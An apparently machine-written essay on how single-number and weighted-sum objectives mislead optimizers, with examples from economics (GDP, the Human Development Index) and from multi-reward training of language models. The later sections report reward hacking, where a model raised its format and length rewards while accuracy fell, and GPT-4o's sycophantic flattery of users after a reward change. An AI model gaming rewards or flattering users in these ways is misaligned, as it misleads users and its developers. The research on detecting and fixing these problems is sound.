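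There is also a case for one shared standard. The National Research Council accepts that a government needs one figure for national inflation even if inflation differs between groups. A single standard for an AI system is easier for outsiders to check than many separate scores, and it keeps the system from applying different safety rules to different people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for standards that suit a system's social role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than a sum of everyone's preferences. Such a standard will suit some people badly, and negotiation may favour those who are already well organized. Its writers must still decide how to weigh the many who enjoy the joke against the few it upsets, but both groups can then read the decision and object to it.

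## When one number for several dimensions misleads an optimizer

A single number can mislead an optimizer even when it has to represent only one person with consistent preferences and every measurement behind it is correct. One number can represent most preferences over several dimensions, but developers usually compute it as a sum with fixed weights, and such a sum can represent very few of them.

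### What one number can represent

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences over bundles of goods if those preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Preferences are complete if, for any two bundles, the person either prefers one or judges them equally good. They are transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. They are continuous if a tiny change to a bundle never turns it from clearly better than another into clearly worse.

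For a person who always wants more of everything, the function is easy to construct. A bundle's utility is the number n for which the person likes the bundle just as much as n units of every good. The tea and coffee household likes 20 packets of tea and 5 of coffee exactly as much as 10 of each, so the first bundle has a utility of 10, which is also √(20 × 5).

Without continuity, there may be no such function. Suppose a doctor ranks treatments by how long the patient survives, and considers comfort only when two survival times are exactly equal. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, point out that no single reward function can represent this kind of "lexicographic" ranking. For every survival time, a comfortable treatment would need a higher number than an uncomfortable one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps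 for different survival times could never overlap, because every treatment with longer survival would need a higher number than any treatment with shorter survival. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that lies in no other gap, but there are more possible survival times than fractions.

In practice, nobody measures survival that finely. If the doctor counts survival in whole days and rates comfort in whole points from 0 to 10, 11 × days + comfort gives the right ranking.

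In a weighted sum like this one, a unit of one dimension is always worth the same amount of another. That is rarely true of people's preferences. For the tea and coffee household, a little more coffee is worth an equal amount of tea when the household has 10 packets of each, but four times as much tea when it has 20 packets of tea and 5 of coffee.

Maximizing a single number can go wrong under any of four conditions:

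- The number leaves out a dimension that matters.
- Its weights stay fixed while the value of an extra unit changes.
- Some dimensions are easier to raise than others.
- People cannot rank the options at all.

### All tea and no coffee

Suppose tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $4. The household gives a shopping program $100 a month and tells it to maximize x + y, the total number of packets. These equal weights are correct when the household has equal amounts of both. But the program buys 100 packets of tea and no coffee, which gives a utility of √(100 × 0) = 0. The best bundle, 50 packets of tea and 12.5 of coffee, has a utility of 25.

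If the program starts from equal amounts and gradually exchanges coffee for tea, it passes through these bundles, all of which cost $100:

| Tea, coffee | Score, x + y | Utility, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 50, 12.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 80, 5 | 85 | 20 |
| 100, 0 | 100 | 0 |

The score keeps rising, while utility rises, peaks and then falls to zero. Overoptimizing a learned reward model produces the same pattern, but here the program measures both quantities perfectly.

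Different weights would not help. With a score of ax + by, each dollar adds a points if the program spends it on tea and b/4 points if it spends it on coffee. The program buys only tea if a is larger and only coffee if b/4 is larger. If they are equal, every way of spending the $100 gets the same score, so the score does not favor the best one. This happens with the weights that are exactly right at the best bundle, where a packet of coffee is worth four of tea. The score is then x/4 + y, which is 25 for both the best bundle and 100 packets of tea.

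A weighted sum works better when each dimension becomes harder to raise the higher it gets, because the optimizer can then score higher by stopping before the extreme. Even so, there may be no weights that lead to a balanced option. Suppose a model can write three answers, whose scores for thoroughness (x) and clarity (y) are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If people value answers at √(xy), only the balanced answer is worth anything to them. With positive weights a and b, it gets 4(a + b) points, but the higher-scoring of the other two always gets at least 5(a + b).

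### A dimension left out

A curved formula can still mislead an optimizer if it omits a good that matters. Suppose the household also needs milk, all three goods cost $1, and it has $90 to spend. Its utility is the cube root of tea × coffee × milk, so the best bundle is 30 of each, for a utility of 30. A program that maximizes √(tea × coffee) balances tea and coffee correctly, but it buys 45 of each and no milk, so utility is zero.

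Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze this problem in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources restrict how high they can all go, and an AI system's objective includes only some of them. They derive the exact conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. This happens because the attributes compete for resources, and the system takes whatever it can from the omitted ones, since lowering them doesn't lower its objective.

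They also show that the person can do better by updating the objective over time. In the example, the household could add milk to the formula when it noticed the milk supply shrinking. This works only if someone notices before the loss becomes serious and the system lets them change the objective.

### Growth and string quartets

Statisticians avoid fixed weights in real GDP by updating them regularly and chaining the results. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that real GDP can still mislead someone choosing between possible futures. Real GDP is a good guide to which of two countries, years or centuries is more prosperous. But in Trammell's view it is only weakly related to which of two courses of technological development would leave people better off.

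In one of Trammell's examples, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by only 1 percent a year. People can benefit only so much from either good, so as food becomes abundant, an extra unit of it is worth less and spending shifts to music. Real GDP growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending shares, so it falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

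The invention itself adds nothing to the index. Performances grow infinitely fast in percentage terms when they start from zero, but at that point people spend nothing on them.

Suppose for simplicity that quartets take half of all spending for 20 years. GDP grows by 3 percent a year and ends 81 percent higher. Without quartets, it would have grown by 5 percent a year and ended 165 percent higher. If the quartets then disappear, the fall in performances can only lower real GDP further. The economy now has the same food as it would have had if quartets had never existed, but its measured GDP is at least 32 percent lower, solely because of the path it took to get there.

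An official whose pay depended on GDP growth would therefore have a reason to ban string quartets. Trammell expects similar cases if robots come to produce nearly everything. Growth might then depend on a few things that remain scarce, such as natural beaches or human company. Banning the rental of beaches and the sale of human labor could make measured growth explode, though it would leave people worse off.

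Trammell gives a reason why greater variety might slow measured growth, though some new goods, such as semiconductors, grow quickly. Suppose a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among n goods, and output of each good grows by 5/n percent a year. An economy with one good then grows by 5 percent a year and an economy with five goods by 1 percent, although the second may be a much better place to live. In such a world, GDP would still be higher in richer countries, fall in recessions, and be higher in later centuries than in earlier ones. These familiar correlations are therefore poor evidence about choices between technologies.

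Trammell accepts that GDP is still useful for the comparisons economists designed it for, such as whether output fell last year. The argument also shows more clearly that GDP can fail than how often it does. Estimating the correlation across possible futures would require a probability for each future, and Trammell does not try to assign them. Trammell doubts that any general replacement for GDP exists and suggests different measures for different questions, such as energy use to measure how fast people are consuming natural resources.

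### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Trammell notes that broader measures of welfare inherit the problems of GDP if they include it or something similar. The best known is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index was an ordinary average of the three components, so a low score on one could always be offset by a high score on another at a constant rate. The 2010 report replaced this with a geometric mean,

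index = (health × education × income)^(1/3),

which penalizes imbalance, as √(xy) does.

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by $0.52 per person per year and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's index.

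The strange result comes from where each scale starts. The health component is proportional to life expectancy minus 20 years, and the income component to the logarithm of income divided by $163. The value of a year of life is therefore

income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20).

In Zimbabwe, where income was about $176 and life expectancy was 47, an extra year of life raised the index only as much as 50 cents of extra income. Income was so close to the index's minimum that the income component was almost zero, so one more dollar raised that component by about 7 percent. An extra year of life raised the health component by less than 4 percent.

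The new formula for the Human Development Index lowered the value placed on longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In a 2010 defence of the new index, Francisco Rodriguez argued that such valuations are not relevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that a trade-off is the ratio of two marginal weights, and that the index's designers had changed the formula because they disliked the old trade-offs. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposes a different formula.

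According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, that formula gives more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings of countries. Health, education and income tend to rise together, so an index can rank countries reasonably even when the trade-offs behind the ranking are absurd. Such trade-offs matter little to someone who only reads the ranking, but a government that set its policies to raise the index would act on them.

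### Raising whatever is easiest

Developers increasingly train language models on the sum of several rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards: one for a correct answer, one for the required format, and one for keeping the response short enough. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

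All three rewards measured what they were meant to measure, and a short, well-formatted, correct answer would have scored the full 3 points. Unlike the shopping program, which was heading for the highest possible total, the model had learned the easy parts first and become stuck below it.

The training method helps explain why. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and training makes those with above-average totals more likely and those with below-average totals less likely. Suppose one answer is correct but long and badly formatted, for a total of 1, and each of the other seven is wrong but short and tidy, for a total of 2. The average is 1.875, so training makes the only correct answer less likely. As correct answers become rarer, the model has fewer chances to learn from them.

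One of the models, Qwen3-4B, answered 55.9 percent of test problems correctly before this training and 37.5 percent after it. Both the sum and the training algorithm contributed to the drop. With PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group in this way, the same equal weights left accuracy at 54.3 percent.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For this kind of collapse, the book recommends making the other rewards depend on whether the answer is correct. In the group of eight, the correct answer would then score 1 and the wrong ones 0.

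A related problem arose in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

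Testing changes one at a time can miss this. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three new signals favors the flattering answer by 0.4. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 with any one signal added and by 0.2 with any two, but it trails by 0.2 with all three.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The case is also a less clean example than the mathematics experiment, because user ratings can themselves favor agreeable answers. Results from standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

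### Whether a scalar reward can be enough

All of these failures involve a badly chosen number, so a better one might avoid them. Some researchers go further and accept the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

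*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes a result in which a goal is a set of preferences over possible outcomes. According to this result, a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for choices under risk: completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and independence. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 50 percent chance of A to a 50 percent chance of B, when the other 50 percent leads to the same outcome in both cases. The fifth concerns how value adds up over time.

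The reward may need a lot of information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a reward that depends only on the present situation can't distinguish keeping a promise from doing the same thing without having promised. A designer can fix this by recording the promise as part of the situation. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Bowling and colleagues allow for behavior that depends on the whole history of events.

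In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that use several rewards as solutions to special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

The two sides partly answer different questions. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable reward exists, but it may be a complicated, curved function of the dimensions. The proof doesn't make that function easy to find, and a fixed weighted sum will usually be a poor substitute for it.

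The disagreement is about completeness, the assumption that a person can always either rank two options or judge them equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better. This differs from judging them equally good, because then an extra $100 for moving would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. No pair of numbers can represent this, because unequal numbers would mean that one option is better, and equal numbers would mean that $100 is enough to decide.

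Comparison data hide such cases because annotators have to pick an answer even when they cannot rank the two, and their choices may then split about evenly. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the answers nearly equal scores, just as it would for two answers that differ only by a comma. A policy that always takes the higher score would choose between political freedom and material security based on a tiny difference in score.

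Defenders of scalar reward can point out that a system that must act alone has to do something, and that some number would justify whatever it does. An assistant, however, can often describe both options and leave the choice to the person, but only if it can tell that the ranking is unsettled. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving each option several scores, or a range instead of a single value. But a system that compares options on many dimensions without weights may find that hardly any option is better than another on all of them.

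### Bending each score before adding

The simplest alternative to a weighted sum is to transform the scores before adding them, so that improvements count for less as a score rises. Maximizing ln x + ln y instead of x + y would have led the shopping program to 50 packets of tea and 12.5 of coffee, because ln x + ln y ranks bundles in the same order as √(xy).

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied this idea to a reward model for harmlessness. The version they chose replaces a harmlessness score r above zero with ln(r + 1), doubles a score below zero, and leaves the helpfulness score unchanged. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both total 2 before the transformation. Afterwards, the first totals 4 − 4 = 0 and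 the second totals 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with and without the transformation, and used language models as judges. The transformed version won 75 percent of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties. With ties counted as half, its preference rate was 61 percent. Together, these figures imply that it won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons, lost 11 percent and tied the rest. It also won 52 percent of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties, so the gain in harmlessness did not make it less helpful.

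The result of this method depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary in a reward model. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would not affect training on a plain sum, but it would affect training on the transformed scores, because answers that used to count as harmful would now lie above zero, where the curve is gentle. The Human Development Index had the same weakness, because its floor of $163 made Zimbabwean income look extremely valuable. A developer who wants to use a curve therefore needs some way to decide which score is barely acceptable, such as asking people directly whether an answer is safe enough.

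### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights as training proceeds. Their method gives a reward more weight if it is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving, and less weight once it is high and stable. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, as averages over three tests:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
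|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The fixed weights scored higher on the equal-weight average, which is the paper's own overall score. Adaptive weights score higher only if accuracy counts more than about 2.1 times as much as format or length. Most people who want mathematics problems solved would give accuracy that much weight, but that judgement can't come from the method.

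In another experiment, models answered questions and cited sources. For a Llama model, the correctness score rose from 37.4 with fixed weights to 65.7 with adaptive ones, and the citation score rose from 81.0 to 85.4. Since both went up, the improvement doesn't depend on how the two scores are weighted. When the rewards were closely correlated, as with helpfulness, correctness and coherence, adaptive weights made little difference.

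The method raises the weight of whatever is lagging, which may not be what matters most. If a model kept failing at a trivial formatting rule, that rule would receive more and more weight. The method does let developers state a preference for some rewards over others. But when Yuan and colleagues set accuracy to count twice as much as each of the other two rewards, average accuracy was 60.2 percent, about the same as without that preference.

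Another approach adjusts the rewards for how much they vary. The usual method adds up each answer's rewards and then compares the totals within a group of answers. GDPO instead standardizes each reward within the group before adding. Suppose that in a group of eight, one answer is correct but badly formatted, five are wrong but well formatted, and two are neither correct nor well formatted. The first six all have a total of 1, so the usual method treats them alike. GDPO gives the correct answer about 1.4 and the well-formatted wrong ones about 0.4, because standardizing gives more weight to a reward that few answers earn.

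Even with standardization, training can make the correct answer less likely. In the earlier group, where seven wrong answers were both short and well formatted, the correct one gains 2.6 for accuracy but loses 2.6 for each of the other two rewards. Standardization also makes each reward's weight depend on how much the current answers differ on it, which need not reflect that reward's importance.

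GDPO's results are mixed. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO raised average accuracy at writing database queries from 65.4 to 67.3 percent for one model and from 70.9 to 71.6 percent for a larger one, with gains of 0.3 points or less on following detailed instructions. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger difference in Qwen3-4B's mathematics score, which was 52.5 percent with GDPO instead of 37.5, though still below the untrained model's. Verma's book has a chapter on GDPO called "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

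Zhai and colleagues point out that GDPO still spreads the credit or blame for each reward over the whole answer, so a missing format tag also counts against the correct parts. Their method directs each reward mainly to the words that affect it, and it raised accuracy on database queries by a further 1.3 and 1.6 points.

### Minimum levels and priorities

A developer can also set a minimum level for one dimension and then maximize another. If the household had told the shopping program to buy at least 10 packets of coffee and then as many packets as possible, it would have bought 60 of tea and 10 of coffee, for a utility of 24.5, close to the best possible 25. A minimum of 5 or of 20 would have given 20, so even a rough guess is far better than no minimum. But a minimum can become impossible to meet. If coffee cost $16 a packet, 10 packets would cost more than the budget.

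Hüyük and colleagues treat such limits as a special case of lexicographic priorities. In one of their simulations, doctors first want a cancer patient's white blood cell count to average at least 5, and only then try to shrink the tumor. The researchers used 1,000 simulated comparisons to estimate two models, one with a single reward and one with two rewards in order of priority. The two-reward model predicted 92.4 percent of new choices correctly, and the single-reward model predicted 89.1 percent. The test favored the two-reward model because the simulated doctors had two priorities.

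They also studied real American data on which patients received donated livers. Under a single weighted sum, one day of greater need, measured by how soon a patient would die without a transplant, was always worth about 1.6 days of extra survival from having one. Under the model with priorities, small differences in need did not matter, but when one patient's need was greater by more than about 65 days, almost no benefit to the other patient could outweigh it. This is consistent with American practice, in which hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and doctors may then decline an organ that would do too little good.

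Ignoring small differences can produce cycles. Suppose B's need is 40 days greater than A's, and C's is 40 days greater than B's, but A would benefit most from the liver and C least. A difference of 40 days is too small to count, so benefit decides, putting A before B and B before C. But C comes before A, because their needs differ by 80 days. The rule therefore doesn't determine which of the three should get the liver. A weighted sum always gives an answer, but it may rely on a trade-off that no doctor would accept.

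### Separate policies for separate rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that training with limits of this kind is often unstable and hard to optimize. They propose training a separate policy for each reward, along with one that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All of these policies share one language model. To choose each word of an answer, the model adds the predictions of the reward policies and subtracts those of the failure policy. A user can then change how much weight each policy gets without training the model again.

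On science questions, the method's overall average with one small model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, was 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Much of that gain came from following the required format. On the harder of the two tests, format compliance rose from 26 to 81 percent and accuracy from 28 to 33 percent. For the largest model, the lead over the best alternative was only 0.6 points. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points for a third model, but its separate scores for that model imply about 2.6.

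Mixing policies still requires choosing weights. Liang and colleagues derive their method from the ideal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failing badly on any one of them. If training worked perfectly, the mixed policy would therefore be the same as one trained directly on that formula. The penalty acts partly like a minimum level for each reward, because a high score on one can't fully make up for a very low score on another. But the weights are the same for every question unless a user changes them.
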